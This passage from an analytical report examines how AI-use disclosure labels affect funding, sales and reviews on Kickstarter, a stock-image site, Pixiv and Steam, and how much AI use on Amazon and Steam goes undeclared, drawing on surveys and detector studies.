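The 39.8% fall may differ from the percentage fall in dollars because Wang and Liang took the logarithm of each project's funding, after adding $1 so that they could include projects that raised nothing. Kim, Jin and Lee avoided this method in their study of an art site, *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (2026), because it doesn't give true percentages. Suppose every AI project would have raised $1,700, and a rule leaves 5% of them with nothing but doesn't affect the rest. Total funding falls by 5%, but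 the logarithmic method gives a fall of about 31%.

### How the wording of a disclosure mattered

Among projects that ended after the rule, Wang and Liang also compared those with an AI disclosure to those without one. A language model graded each disclosure on how much of the work AI had done, how specific the explanation was and how authentic it sounded, meaning personal and honest rather than generic. Separate software scored how positive the tone was. The table converts their estimates into the percentage by which projects with a disclosure raised less than similar projects without one.

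| Feature of the disclosure | Shortfall when the feature is low | Shortfall when it is high |
|---|---|---|
| AI involvement | 74% | 88% |
| Specific explanation | 84% | 59% |
| Authentic tone | 86% | 54% |
| Positive tone | 71% | 84% |

Shortfalls were larger among projects with heavier AI involvement or a very positive tone, and smaller among those whose disclosures were specific or sounded authentic. But even the projects with the most authentic disclosures raised about half as much as those with no disclosure. A short notice probably did not cause such a large gap by itself. Projects with a disclosure probably differed in other ways, and creators who explain their AI use carefully may also plan their projects carefully.

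Four online experiments give better evidence about wording. Wang and Liang took disclosures from real Kickstarter projects and had ChatGPT rewrite them to reverse one feature, for example by making a specific explanation vague. Each participant read one version and rated their willingness to pledge on a seven-point scale. The researchers analyzed responses from 266 people after excluding 52 who hadn't noticed the intended feature. Including those 52 gave similar results.

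| Feature | Willingness to pledge when low | Willingness to pledge when high |
|---|---|---|
| AI involvement | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| Specific explanation | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| Authentic tone | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| Positive tone | 4.6 | 3.2 |

The experiments point to two reasons. Participants rated the creator less competent when AI had done most of the work (2.6 instead of 5.8). When the tone was very positive, they suspected "AI washing", or exaggerated claims about what AI can do, which also made the creator seem less competent. An authentic tone helped mostly by reducing this suspicion. A specific explanation reduced it too, but helped mainly by making the creator seem more competent.

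As in the short-story experiments, general dislike could have lowered every score. More importantly, everyone read some kind of disclosure, so the experiments show that wording matters but can't show whether disclosing AI use costs a project money. Only the Kickstarter data provide evidence on that.

### How much of the fall the rule caused

The keywords give a fair comparison only if they pick out the same kinds of project before and after the rule. They caught 97% of the projects with a disclosure, but Wang and Liang couldn't run the same check on earlier projects, which had no disclosures. Before the rule, a creator who used an image generator for a card game could leave that out of the description, and the project would count as non-AI. Creators who did mention AI probably saw it as a selling point, and their projects raised about 25% more than similar ones.

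Once creators had to disclose AI use, some may have started mentioning it in their project descriptions too. Suppose 100 AI projects raise $10,000 each both before and after the rule, but the keyword search now also includes 100 projects of a kind that has always raised $5,000 each. The average falls from $10,000 to $7,500, even though backers fund both kinds of project just as they did before.

The keywords also matched many projects without a disclosure. About 5,300 projects matched over the two years. If they were spread over time like other projects, about 3,060 ended after the rule, but only 1,185 of these had a disclosure. Some of the other creators may have concealed their AI use, and some had nothing to declare. The keyword list includes the AI models Gemini and LLaMA, for example, whose names could also match a zodiac pendant or a picture book about llamas.

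If the disclosures alone caused the average fall, they must have cut funding by more than 70% for the projects that displayed them. AI labels lowered ratings of short stories by only about 6%. A small loss of appeal could lose a project many backers when they have hundreds of others to choose from, but the gap between 6% and 70% is still very large.

Wang and Liang ran a second analysis that did not rely on keywords. They matched each project that disclosed AI use with a similar one from before the rule, and did the same for projects that disclosed none. The estimated drops grew to 63% in funds raised and 47% in backers. But the matched earlier projects may not have used AI, so these estimates combine the effect of disclosing AI with the effect of using it, including any drop in quality that backers could see on the campaign page.

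Attitudes to AI may also have changed during the same two years. ChatGPT appeared a few months into the study period, and AI projects may have benefited from the early excitement. If the novelty wore off, or if more backers heard about artists' objections, AI projects would have lost funding even without the disclosure rule. Comparing Kickstarter's AI projects with those on a crowdfunding site without such a rule would help separate the effect of the rule from that of changing attitudes.

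Finally, stronger creators may have stopped using AI, or stopped mentioning it. Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026), in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, surveyed 378 professional visual artists and found that most strongly opposed using generative AI. If professionals on Kickstarter agree, beginners will make up a larger share of the creators who disclose AI use. Wang and Liang counted each creator's earlier successful projects, but this captures only part of the difference between creators who disclose AI use and those who don't.

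Wang and Liang argued that any concealment would make their estimates too small, because some of the supposedly AI-free projects would have used AI. This is reasonable if the creators who conceal AI are typical. But if skilled creators find it easiest to hide their AI use, the comparison group gains strong projects and the disclosed group is left with weaker ones, which makes the estimated fall too large.

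The fall appears in funds, backers and success rates, so AI projects very probably lost support relative to others. The share of this loss caused by the disclosure is much less certain.

### What pledges can't show about quality

Pledges reflect what backers expect, not what they later receive. Wang and Liang studied only short-term funding and had no data on whether creators delivered on time or whether backers liked what they received. Suppose the rule stops ten AI projects from reaching their goals. The average delivered game improves if those projects would have produced shoddy games, but gets worse if they came from careful designers who disclosed using AI for a few illustrations. The funding figures would be the same in both cases.

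Backers responded to how much of the work AI had done, which may be a useful clue to quality. But they also responded to how the disclosure was written, which creators can improve without improving the product. ChatGPT wrote one of the two versions of each disclosure in the experiments, so a careless creator could probably ask it for a persuasive one.

### When a stock-image marketplace admitted AI work

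Researchers can learn more about supply from image marketplaces, because they can examine the works themselves. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied a large site where businesses and journalists license photographs and illustrations. In December 2022, the site announced that it would accept AI-generated images as long as artists labelled them. It kept its ban on AI images of real brands, mainly for copyright reasons. Goldberg and Lam could therefore compare 1,445 search terms where AI images could appear, such as "tennis ball", with 395 brand names where they couldn't.

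The most recent estimates are in a talk abstract, *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026). They show how markets that admitted AI images changed relative to markets that didn't.

| Outcome | All images or artists | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |
| Measured quality | +10% | +2% |

Buyers bought many AI images even though the site labelled them and let buyers filter them out. Sales of human-made images fell more than their production did, which suggests that some buyers switched to AI images.

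In the 2025 draft, Goldberg and Lam measured quality with software trained on images from before the change to predict which ones would sell. Given one image that had sold and one that hadn't, the software ranked the sold one higher about 72% of the time. Its scores are close to a measure of quality that ignores how a work was made, because they are based on the choices of buyers who had seen no AI labels. But an image can score well because it resembles images that sold before, even if the site already has thousands like it.

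The size of the improvement is also uncertain. Overall quality rose by about 2% in the 2025 draft and by 10% in the newer estimates. The draft found that AI images added variety, but Goldberg later reported that they were heavily concentrated in a narrow range of characteristics, which may limit their value to buyers.

The weaker human artists seem to have left the marketplace, since the average quality of new human-made images rose slightly. Adverse selection would have driven out the best artists first. "The good ones stay and the bad ones leave," Goldberg said in Waikar's *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (2025). But the draft also reports that sales of human-made images became concentrated among fewer artists, which suggests that some of those who left had been selling a substantial number of images.

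This marketplace also differs from Akerlof's used-car market in ways that could have protected quality without any label. The site sets a uniform price, so an influx of poor images can't lower what a good artist earns per licence, although it can reduce the number of licences sold. Buyers can judge most of an image from its thumbnail before choosing it. Staff review every submission and reject spam and images with technical faults. Artists who mislabel an image risk losing their account and everything in it. A storefront that adds a label without these other protections may not get the same result.

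### Why human artists left

Many artists stopped contributing before AI images could have taken their sales. The site put its new policy into effect six months after announcing it. In those six months, the number of active artists not using AI fell by about 16%, compared with 22% in the later period, according to the 2025 draft. They may have expected to lose customers or objected to the site's decision.

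Artists can also leave because of how AI companies use their work. *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) studied the photo site Unsplash, which released 25,000 contributors' images as AI training data in 2020. The affected photographers uploaded less and were significantly more likely to leave, according to Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*. In *Hiding From Generative AI*, Lin (2024) found that digital artists on the art site DeviantArt published 21% fewer works after it added an image generator and made artworks available for training by default.

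The best evidence that competition matters too comes from Pixiv, a site for anime and manga art. Pixiv requires creators to say whether a work is AI-generated and displays the answer publicly. Kim and colleagues examined what happened after October 2022, when another company released NovelAI's image generator, which was unusually good at this style. They compared illustrators with comic artists, who faced less competition from the tool because it was poor at keeping a character looking the same from panel to panel.

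Illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to those of comic artists, and by 14.3% among those who regularly linked to sites where they sold work. Uploads fell more among artists who drew characters from the franchises that attracted the most AI images. Illustrations also received fewer bookmarks, which suggests that AI work diverted viewers' attention.

Fewer than 0.5% of established illustrators switched to making mainly AI work. Newcomers posted most of the AI work. Those who specialised in AI illustrations uploaded about 15 works a month, compared with 1.6 for established illustrators. The public label did not prevent competition from these newcomers. Kim and colleagues suggested putting AI work on separate pages and limiting mass uploads.

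Artists may do better where customers order custom work. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023) found that the arrival of generative AI brought established artists on a platform for commissioned art 116% more orders and 65% more revenue. This may be because customers still needed an artist to make small changes to an image, which the AI tools of the time did badly.

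### Separating admission from labelling

None of these studies isolates the effect of labels. The stock-image site began requiring labels under the same policy that admitted AI images, so its results reflect both changes. The change studied on Pixiv was the release of a new tool. Labels might have kept more human artists in business, or they might have made no difference.

Goldberg and Lam acknowledged that they observed no variation in labelling. They suggested that labels may still help human and AI work to coexist, and pointed to pictures of people, where fewer human artists left. But the site required the same labels on landscapes, so labels alone can't explain the difference. Pictures of people also need a signed release from anyone recognisable in them, which Goldberg and Lam noted may be harder to obtain for an AI-generated figure.

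Fu (2026), in *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior*, compared two Chinese art sites that took opposite positions on AI. Creators became less active on Lofter after it launched an image generator, and more active on Graffiti Kingdom after it banned AI art, at least in the short term. Lofter withdrew its generator within days, so artists were probably reacting more to the site's attitude than to competition. Artists might read a disclosure rule as support for AI or as opposition to it, since the rule accepts AI work but also marks it as different.

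To measure the effect of labels alone, researchers need a marketplace that already sells AI work and introduces labels for only part of its catalogue. Itch.io came close to this in November 2026, when it made disclosure compulsory for several more categories but not for video games. Comparing changes in those categories with changes in video games would separate the effect of disclosure from that of the site's new search filter and its deletion of bulk uploads, if both affected all categories about equally.

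## What sales and reviews on Steam show

Developers released 18,409 games on Steam in 2024, 2,215 of them with an AI label. In 2026, they had released 29,554 games by 1 December, 12,311 of them with the label. GamesRadar+'s *Valve doesn't want to talk about it* reports these figures from SteamDB, an independent database that tracks Steam's store pages.

| Year | New games | Labelled | Share labelled | Unlabelled |
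|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 18,409 | 2,215 | 12% | 16,194 |
| 2025 | 21,170 | 4,677 | 22% | 16,493 |
| 2026, to 1 December | 29,554 | 12,311 | 42% | 17,243 |

The number of unlabelled games didn't fall as the number of labelled games increased. Yearly releases grew by 11,145 between 2024 and 2026, and labelled games made up about nine-tenths of that growth. These figures compare the first eleven months of 2026 with all of 2024. If December matches the average of the earlier months, the labelled share of the growth will be closer to four-fifths.

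*Three years of AI on Steam*, a separate count by a blogger who writes as fragwyz, covers the store pages of 53,597 games released between July 2023 and July 2026. Over that period, releases without an AI label rose from about 1,030 to 1,320 a month, and releases with one rose from about 13 to 530. Labelled games accounted for 60% to 90% of the growth, depending on which months fragwyz compared, which is a wider range than in the other count.

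So there is no sign yet that developers who avoid AI are leaving Steam in large numbers, the way artists left the stock-image site that admitted AI work. But many games take years to make, so if a developer gave up in 2025, the number of releases might not reflect it until 2027. The unlabelled games also include some whose developers hid their use of AI. For example, if 5% of unlabelled games secretly used AI in 2024 and 15% did in 2026, the number of games made without AI that must be disclosed would have fallen by about 5%.

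Journalists can easily confuse these yearly counts with the number of labelled games in Steam's whole catalogue. *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* reports that this total had passed 10,000 by February 2026, more than twice the number of labelled games released in 2025. The total includes older games whose developers added the label later.

Other figures also count products that aren't games. Of 11,127 games, demos and add-ons launched in a single month, 83% never had more than ten people playing at once. GamesRadar+ reported this in its headline as a finding about most games. Steam had only 3,765 new games in October 2026, according to *Valve cancels February’s Steam Next Fest as game reviews take 12 days* (Popa, 2026).

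### Fewer reviews for labelled games

Valve doesn't publish sales figures, so analysts usually estimate them from the number of reviews a game receives. In *AI in Games*, Burton (2025) used first-month reviews to study how AI use affects sales. The analysis, done for the market-data company Game Oracle, covered 9,879 games released between January and October 2025, excluding spam and free-to-play games. PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds 'AI stigma' on Steam* reports that 17.9% of these games carried an AI disclosure label.

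Tech4Gamers' *AI Use In Games Leads To 40-60% Drop In Sales, Study Reveals* reports that labelled games received about 4 reviews in their first month, compared with 7 for unlabelled games. Nearly 20% of labelled games received no reviews, compared with 15% of unlabelled games. Among games with at least 100 reviews, a typical labelled game had 84.6% positive reviews, compared with 88.3% for a typical unlabelled game.

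After Burton adjusted for publisher, developer experience and type of game, labelled games had about 53% fewer reviews than unlabelled ones. The unadjusted gap, 4 reviews against 7, is about 43%. If labelled games had sold badly only because beginners made them, adjusting for experience should have narrowed the gap. But the two percentages may be based on different kinds of average, so the comparison is only suggestive.

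The 53% is Burton's estimate of the effect of a developer using AI, so it includes any harm that AI did to the game itself, such as clumsy translations or mismatched art. Even with perfect adjustments for everything else, it would not measure the label penalty alone.

Burton also assumed that developers declare their AI use honestly, reasoning that few would risk their main source of income by breaking Valve's rule. This is optimistic, because influencers often failed to declare paid posts even where they could be fined.

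According to PC Gamer, the analysis found that AI made no difference to low-quality games and that the loss was greater for larger and more accomplished developers. The first finding could partly reflect how few reviews low-quality games get, because a fall from four reviews to two is harder to distinguish from chance than a fall from 400 to 200.

For the second finding, Tech4Gamers quotes Game Oracle as reporting a loss of 40% to 60% "if 'good' studios are using AI". The condition suggests the range may depend on an assumption about which studios use AI, in which case it doesn't directly measure established studios' losses.

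### Whether budget or care could explain the gap

No adjustment can cover every difference between AI users and other developers, so Burton estimated how strong an omitted factor would have to be to explain the result. According to the estimate, quoted in PC Gamer, the factor would have to multiply the odds of using AI by 2.7 and also cut reviews by 22%, apart from any effect of publisher backing or experience. For example, if 15% of developers without the factor used AI, about 32% of those with it would have to.

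The 22% looks too low, since explaining the whole 53% gap would probably take a stronger factor. If a factor that developers either have or lack cuts reviews by 22%, it can't create a gap of more than 22%, even if every AI user has it and nobody else does. Burton may have meant a factor that varies by degree, or one just strong enough to make the result statistically unclear.

Suppose a game with a proper budget receives 100 reviews and a game without one receives 20. If 90% of labelled games and half of unlabelled games have no proper budget, labelled games average 28 reviews and unlabelled games average 60. Labelled games therefore receive 53% fewer reviews, although neither the label nor the AI had any effect.

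A fivefold difference is believable on Steam. In the census of 53,597 games, the top 1% took about 94% of estimated revenue, and 28% of games had no reviews. It is less clear whether budgets differ that much between labelled and unlabelled games. A developer who can't pay an illustrator has a strong reason to use an image generator, and probably can't pay for advertising either. Adjusting for publishers removes some of this difference, but it treats two first-time developers without publishers as alike even if one has $50,000 in savings and the other has none.

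Prices only weakly support the budget explanation. *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* puts the average price of a paid labelled game at $10.23, compared with $11.41 for all paid games on Steam. Labelled games are also more than twice as likely to be casual games (28.7% compared with 12.7%), which are often cheap to make, but Burton adjusted for the type of game.

Care is a better candidate because Burton had no measure of it. Experience counts the games a developer has made before, which doesn't tell us how much work went into this one. A developer who generates all the art in an afternoon may also skip testing, write a poor store page and release the game without promoting it. An experienced studio can be careless too, particularly if it uses AI to finish a project it no longer believes in.

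Labelled games sold less in 2025 than unlabelled games that looked similar in the data. Differences in budget and care together could plausibly account for much of that gap, so the analysis doesn't show that the label halved any game's sales.

### What the full census adds

fragwyz compared labelled and unlabelled games launched in the same month, because older games have had longer to collect reviews. Labelled games were about 55% as likely as unlabelled ones to reach 100 reviews, or roughly 3,000 sales.

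This is similar to the gap Burton found, and it covers a much longer period. But it doesn't adjust for experience, publisher or genre, so it can't show whether Burton's adjustments removed the selection effect.

The ratio has not improved in two years, while the share of new games with the label rose from about 7% to about a third. So far, the label predicts poor sales about as well as it did in 2024. If careful developers had taken up AI faster than careless ones, labelled games should have started to catch up, making the label a weaker predictor. Two opposite changes could be offsetting each other, with AI use spreading among skilled studios while more people upload games they barely made.

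Total revenue is a weaker guide to how typical games perform. Labelled games' share of estimated sales rose from 3–6% in 2024 to 10–27% in late 2025 and 2026. But the two best-selling labelled games often earned 45% to 79% of all labelled revenue in a quarter, so one success on the scale of *Arc Raiders* can shift the overall share. The estimates are also rough, since fragwyz assumed 30 sales per review, all at full price.

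Buyers may learn more from the explanations under the label than from the label itself. fragwyz compared the wording of the explanations for 138 labelled games with at least 1,000 reviews to the wording for 400 randomly chosen games with fewer than 50 reviews after nine months or more.

| Feature of the disclosure | Successful games | Unsuccessful games |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions AI art, images or textures | 57% | 72% |
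| Mentions AI voices | 24% | 8% |
| Mentions translation or localisation | 18% | 6% |
| Says that people reviewed or refined the output | 21% | 12% |
| Typical length | 22 words | 13 words |

Buyers have less reason to expect a careless game when its notice mentions AI translation than when the notice is a single line about AI paintings. Some of this difference reflects studio size, because larger companies are more likely to translate their games and to have someone who writes careful notices. As on Kickstarter, though, careless creators could easily copy the wording.

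### What ratings and written reviews show

Ratings should reflect quality better than sales do, because reviewers have played the game. For *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games*, Bazzaz and Cooper collected 508,192 English-language reviews. Reviewers recommended labelled games 68.4% of the time, compared with 86.3% for the comparison group.

That comparison group consisted only of games tagged as having procedural generation, in which rules written by the developers produce levels, maps or items. Players apply the tag themselves, mostly to kinds of game where they want a different dungeon each time. The 18-point gap is therefore between two unusual groups, and buyers can't use it to judge how much worse labelled games are than the rest of the store.

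The gap in recommendation rates was 8 points among paid games (78.9% for labelled games and 86.9% for procedural ones) and 33 points among free games. But when Bazzaz and Cooper sorted games by genre, labelled games in the free-to-play group did slightly better than procedural ones, so the result for free games seems to depend on how they grouped the games.

Only 4.7% of the reviews of labelled games mentioned AI, and about half of those still recommended the game. Excluding all the reviews that mentioned AI would raise the recommendation rate from 68.4% to about 69.3%. Open objections to AI therefore explain very little of the gap, although the label may have influenced reviewers who didn't mention AI.

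Some players gave negative reviews to games they enjoyed because the games contained AI-generated content. One called a game close to perfect but could not recommend it because of AI artwork in the scenery. Even ratings from people who finished a game therefore reflect their views on AI as well as the game's quality. People who refuse to buy AI games leave no reviews, so a label could greatly reduce a game's sales while its rating stays the same, or even rises because only players who tolerate AI remain.

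Reviewers also complained about partial disclosure. One developer had declared only some AI-generated audio and music, and a player who believed there was more objected to the dishonesty. Other reviewers began to doubt everything in a game once they had noticed several AI-generated parts. A developer who declares a little and hides the rest can lose more trust than the label alone would have lost them, but only if players notice faults in the hidden parts.

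In *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam*, Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic (2026) examined whether negative reviews of labelled games contained more AI-related criticism than those of unlabelled games. They searched for words such as "AI-generated", "stolen" and "soulless". The rate was 22.3% for labelled games and 17.2% for unlabelled ones. The difference of 5.1 percentage points had a margin of error from −3.0 to 12.9, so it could easily be due to chance.

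That comparison used 70 labelled games but only 19 unlabelled ones, because the researchers excluded games with fewer than 30 negative reviews. Words such as "lazy" can also appear in complaints unrelated to AI. Wiesinger and colleagues therefore described their result as an association and did not claim that the label caused any criticism.

In *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development*, Madanamootoo and Alla (2026) were more positive about how players receive labelled games. The median labelled game in their sample had 85.9% positive reviews, which they considered typical of Steam's catalogue. Both are co-founders of AI companies, and one runs a platform that sells AI planning tools to game developers, a conflict of interest they acknowledged. They also noted that the label shows only that AI played some part in production, so their figures can't describe games made entirely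 by AI.

Their median is close to Burton's 84.6% for labelled games with at least 100 reviews. The much lower 68.4% is calculated by weighting every review equally, so a few poorly rated games with thousands of reviews can pull it down. A typical labelled game that finds an audience seems to satisfy its players nearly as well as other games do, but this is little evidence about the many labelled games that never find an audience.

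### Three explanations for the same gap

Labelled games might sell less because they are weaker. Their makers may have less money, skill or patience, or AI may have made parts of the games worse. If the games would have sold less even without the label, the difference is a selection effect. Buyers who avoid labelled games because they expect them to be weaker are using the label as intended.

A label penalty would produce the same figures. Under such a penalty, buyers pass over games they would have enjoyed, either because they object to AI or assume the developer didn't try. A good game made with AI would then lose sales it would have kept if its developer had hidden the AI use.

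Undisclosed AI use can distort the comparison between labelled and unlabelled games in either direction. Suppose labelled games average 4 reviews and games made without AI average 7, a gap of 43%. If a fifth of the unlabelled games secretly used AI and averaged 12 reviews, the unlabelled average would rise to 8 and the gap to 50%. If the games with undisclosed AI averaged only 4 reviews, the gap would shrink to about 38%. Analysts who can't identify these games don't know which way to correct their figures.

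False suspicion of AI use can lower the ratings of unlabelled games too, which makes the gap between them and labelled games look smaller. Vice's *Steam Reviews Have a Serious AI Problem That Needs to Be Fixed* reports that after the role-playing game *Shrine's Legacy* came out in October 2025, players left negative reviews accusing its developers of using AI, which the developers denied.

### Games that gained the label after release

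Some games could help separate these explanations because they were on sale both with and without the label. Using the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, fragwyz found that 22% of labelled games with significant revenue had added the label after release. Many added it around January 2026, when Valve rewrote its rule.

Researchers could use an event study, lining up games by the date each gained the label and tracking what happened before and after. For each game, they would record the number of new reviews each week and the share that were positive, then do the same for similar games of the same age that never gained a label. They would need this comparison because most games sell fewer copies as they get older.

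If a game's new reviews fell more than those of similar games when its AI disclosure label appeared, lower quality couldn't explain the drop, because the game itself hadn't changed.

| Explanation | What the event study should find |
|---|---|
| Labelled games are weaker | No sudden change when the label appears |
| Buyers penalise the label | New reviews, positive ratings or both fall after the label appears |
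| Concealers raise the unlabelled average | Before they had the label, these games did better than games made without AI |

The explanations can all be partly true, and the study could show how much each contributes. It would need to leave out games that added AI content in the same week as the label, since players might be reacting to the content rather than the label. A public accusation would cause a similar problem, because the bad publicity could reduce sales and push the developer to add the label. Games that added it in response to Valve's new wording are better evidence, because the timing had little to do with how the games were doing.

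After the rewrite, developers who had declared only AI-written code no longer needed the notice. If some removed it and their sales then rose compared with those of similar games, that would also suggest the label had been hurting sales.

An event study would still mainly measure the label's effect on established games. fragwyz looked for late labels only among games that earned significant revenue. If the 22% also held for the 138 labelled games with at least 1,000 reviews, only about 30 of them would be suitable. Those games would already have made most of their sales, and buyers could read hundreds of reviews beside the new label. A first-time developer's game shows the label from its first day, when buyers have little else to judge it by, so the penalty could be much larger for such games.

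### Whether the label ruins a developer's chances

Tim Sweeney, chief executive of Epic Games, said that Steam's AI disclosures make it "much, much, much harder" for a developer to succeed, as Koselke reported. Epic runs a competing store and so has a commercial interest in criticising Steam, but that doesn't make the objection wrong.

The sales data are consistent with Sweeney's claim but don't prove it. Labelled games succeed less often, but most games on Steam fail with or without a label. The median game with any reviews earns an estimated $300. Burton also found little or no loss for weak games, so the label probably isn't what stops most small developers from making a living. None of the Steam studies looks separately at unknown developers of good games, who may have the most to lose.

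Even so, most workers in the industry survey that PC Gamer reported want mandatory disclosure. Madanamootoo and Alla cite another survey, of more than 2,300 game professionals, in which 52% said generative AI was having a negative effect on the industry, up from 18% two years earlier. In the same survey, 36% said they used the tools in their work.

Supporters can answer Sweeney that if a label reduces sales, it gives buyers information they wanted. They can add that without labels, a studio that paid actors and illustrators has higher costs but looks no different on the store page from competitors that didn't. This answer works for sales lost to people who object to AI, but not for sales lost to people who would happily play a game with AI portraits and skip it only because they wrongly take the label as a sign of carelessness. The main gap in the sales data is that they don't show how many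 of the lost buyers belong to each group.

Valve has kept the label but refused to restrict AI use. At a developer event in South Korea in October 2026, Tom Giardino of Valve's Steam Business Team said the company did not want to be "gatekeepers telling developers which tools they should or shouldn't use" (Lee, 2026, *Valve Responds to Developers Fearing AI Slop and Clones*). A developer had asked about blackmailers who threatened to copy games with AI and release the copies first. Giardino replied that clones existed long before AI, and advised developers to build a community and keep improving their games.

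Valve staff also discussed Steam Next Fest, a regular showcase of free demos. For the first two days, Steam shows the demos almost at random, then recommends them based on each player's tastes. This gives unknown developers a fair chance and makes the recommendations harder to manipulate. Valve admitted that the random period also gives careless games some exposure, according to 薯泥 (2026) in *Valve承認Steam AI垃圾遊戲氾濫但解方還在想 暫不限制開發者上架*. The company said it would rather improve recommendations than limit who can publish.

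### A hurdle that doesn't depend on AI

A week later, Valve did make publishing slightly harder. Developers must now run a game through Steam for at least five minutes before submitting it for review. Valve tries to review each submission within three to five business days, but reviews were taking up to 12. It said that much of the delay came from games that failed and needed a second review. Popa reported that Valve sometimes received games nobody had ever played through Steam. Kerr (2026), in *Valve says Steam reviews are taking 12 business days*, noted that Valve wanted more games to pass the first time.

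Valve's explanation did not mention AI, and some developers disputed it. *'Steam's Review Queue Is Clogged Up by AI Slop'* (McFerran, 2026) reported that these developers blamed careless AI games for the queue. Both accounts could be true, because more submissions and a higher failure rate would each add to the reviewers' work. SteamDB's counts support the developers on the number of submissions, since most of the additional games carry the label.

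The new check didn't clear the queue in time. On 30 November, Valve cancelled the Next Fest planned for February 2027, again citing a large rise in submissions. October's event had included 7,240 demos, 65% more than June's. The next event will be in June 2027.

Careful developers therefore lost a showcase and waited longer for approval, whether or not buyers could tell their games from carelessly made ones. This crowding out differs from adverse selection, and an AI label cannot prevent it, because buyers see the label only after Valve's staff have reviewed the game.

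Plunkett (2026) argued in *Valve Unwilling To Mention Enormous AI-Generated Elephant In Room* that Valve's measures do not address the source of the problem and that it needs to confront AI games far more directly. But a stricter rule for AI games would depend on the same declarations as the label. If labelling a game meant a longer wait or a higher fee, developers would have another reason to conceal their AI use, and those who disclosed it would be penalised.

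The five-minute check avoids this problem because Steam can record whether somebody has launched a game, so Valve doesn't have to rely on the developer's honesty. Developers gain nothing by lying about AI, and a careful developer who used AI has already met the requirement by testing the game. Valve gave only the practical reason about repeat reviews, but the check also fits the company's refusal to judge developers' tools.

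The check is very easy to pass, however. Somebody who uploads 30 games would spend only two and a half hours on it, and could do something else while each game runs. It should catch games that don't start, but a dull game that runs for five minutes will pass.

A higher fee would discourage bulk uploads more effectively, but it would also shut out many small developers. GamesRadar+'s *Steam's AI slop problem shouldn't be fixed by making it harder* quotes an objection from a developer who worked on *Half-Life 2* and *Portal 2*: "You can't just charge everybody $3,000". A $3,000 fee would be ten times what the median game with any reviews earns. Raising the fee with each additional game a developer submits in a month would spare most newcomers, though bulk uploaders might avoid the increases by opening more accounts.

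## How much AI use goes undeclared

A storefront can count only the works whose creators declare AI use, so the undeclared share depends on an estimate of total AI use. *Steam games with AI disclosures*, from the independent database GaugeDB, reports that 41% of games released so far in 2026 declared AI use. If 50% of those games contained AI content that Valve's rule covers, 18% of the AI games went undeclared (9 of every 50). If the true share was 60%, 32% went undeclared (19 of every 60). A modest error in the estimate of AI use therefore produces a large error in the estimate of concealment.

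Researchers and journalists have studied undeclared AI use by asking creators, running detectors over a catalogue, uploading AI files to see whether platforms label them, and collecting cases that became public. These methods measure different things, and none shows how much of the AI use on a storefront goes undeclared.

### Asking creators

In a 2025 survey of 1,229 authors by the book-promotion company BookBub, about 45% used generative AI in their work, and 74% of those didn't tell readers. But much of this nondisclosure breaks no rule. Of the authors who used AI, 81% used it for research, and the next most common uses were marketing and plotting. Amazon's disclosure rule exempts research and brainstorming but covers AI-written passages, which some respondents said they used. The survey asked about telling readers, so an author who had declared everything to Amazon could still be among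 the 74%.

Other surveys found similar or lower use. Publishers Weekly (2025) reported that 42% of 291 fiction authors used AI at least sometimes. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* reported that 33% of UK novelists used it, mainly for tasks such as finding information. Surveys like these probably underestimate how many people conceal their AI use, because those who hide it from customers may also hide it from researchers or not reply.

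For games, surveys seem to show less AI use than developers declare. TechSpot reports that 30% of respondents at game studios in the 2026 Game Developers Conference survey used generative AI tools, compared with 58% at publishing, support and marketing companies. A Ziva blog post on the same survey put use for player-facing features at only 5%. Yet 41% of this year's Steam games carry a notice disclosing AI use.

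The figures conflict because the survey counts people and GaugeDB counts games. A studio with 100 employees might release one game in three years, while someone working alone with an image generator might release ten in a year. Company-level figures are even less useful for estimating undeclared use. Video Games Chronicle compared Steam's declarations with an earlier survey in which 52% of developers worked at companies that used generative AI, but a large company would count even if only its marketing team used a chatbot. Subtracting the declared share from any of these survey figures would not show how many developers conceal AI use.

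### Running detectors over Amazon's catalogue

Detectors can estimate AI use without relying on creators to declare it. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 Amazon ebooks through the detector Pangram. The share of new books with AI text was close to zero until the end of 2022. It rose to 30% during 2023 and 45% during 2024, and passed 60% during 2025.

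Two checks support these figures. The detector flagged hardly any of the nearly 10,000 books it checked from 2020 to 2022, mostly before ChatGPT. Amazon's monthly releases also rose from about 100,000 in mid-2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. If AI accounted for all the growth, its share at the peak would be about 67% (200,000 of 300,000).

*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the full text of 14,419 genre-fiction ebooks, nearly all self-published, released between January 2023 and March 2026. The detector flagged more than a quarter of the passages in 20% of the books, a quarter or fewer in another 17%, and none in 63%. The shares with flagged passages are probably lower than Reimers and Waldfogel's because the sample left out books that barely sold, as well as nonfiction such as travel guides, where AI text is especially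 common.

Buyers weren't told whether any of the 14,419 books contained AI text. Some authors who used AI may still have followed Amazon's rule and declared it, but Amazon keeps those declarations private, so only Amazon could compare them with the detector's results. The two studies therefore show how much AI text reaches readers without a label, not how much of it authors failed to declare.

Detector-based counts may also include AI help that Amazon exempts from disclosure. Chakrabarty and colleagues counted every passage that Pangram didn't label as human-written, which could include an author's own prose after AI polishing. This matters less for Reimers and Waldfogel's results, because only about 5% of their previews fell between fully human and fully AI. Undercounting is harder to rule out. A text detector can't identify an AI-made cover, and it may miss prose from a model trained to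 imitate a particular author, so the people best at hiding AI use are the most likely to go uncounted.

### Uploading test files

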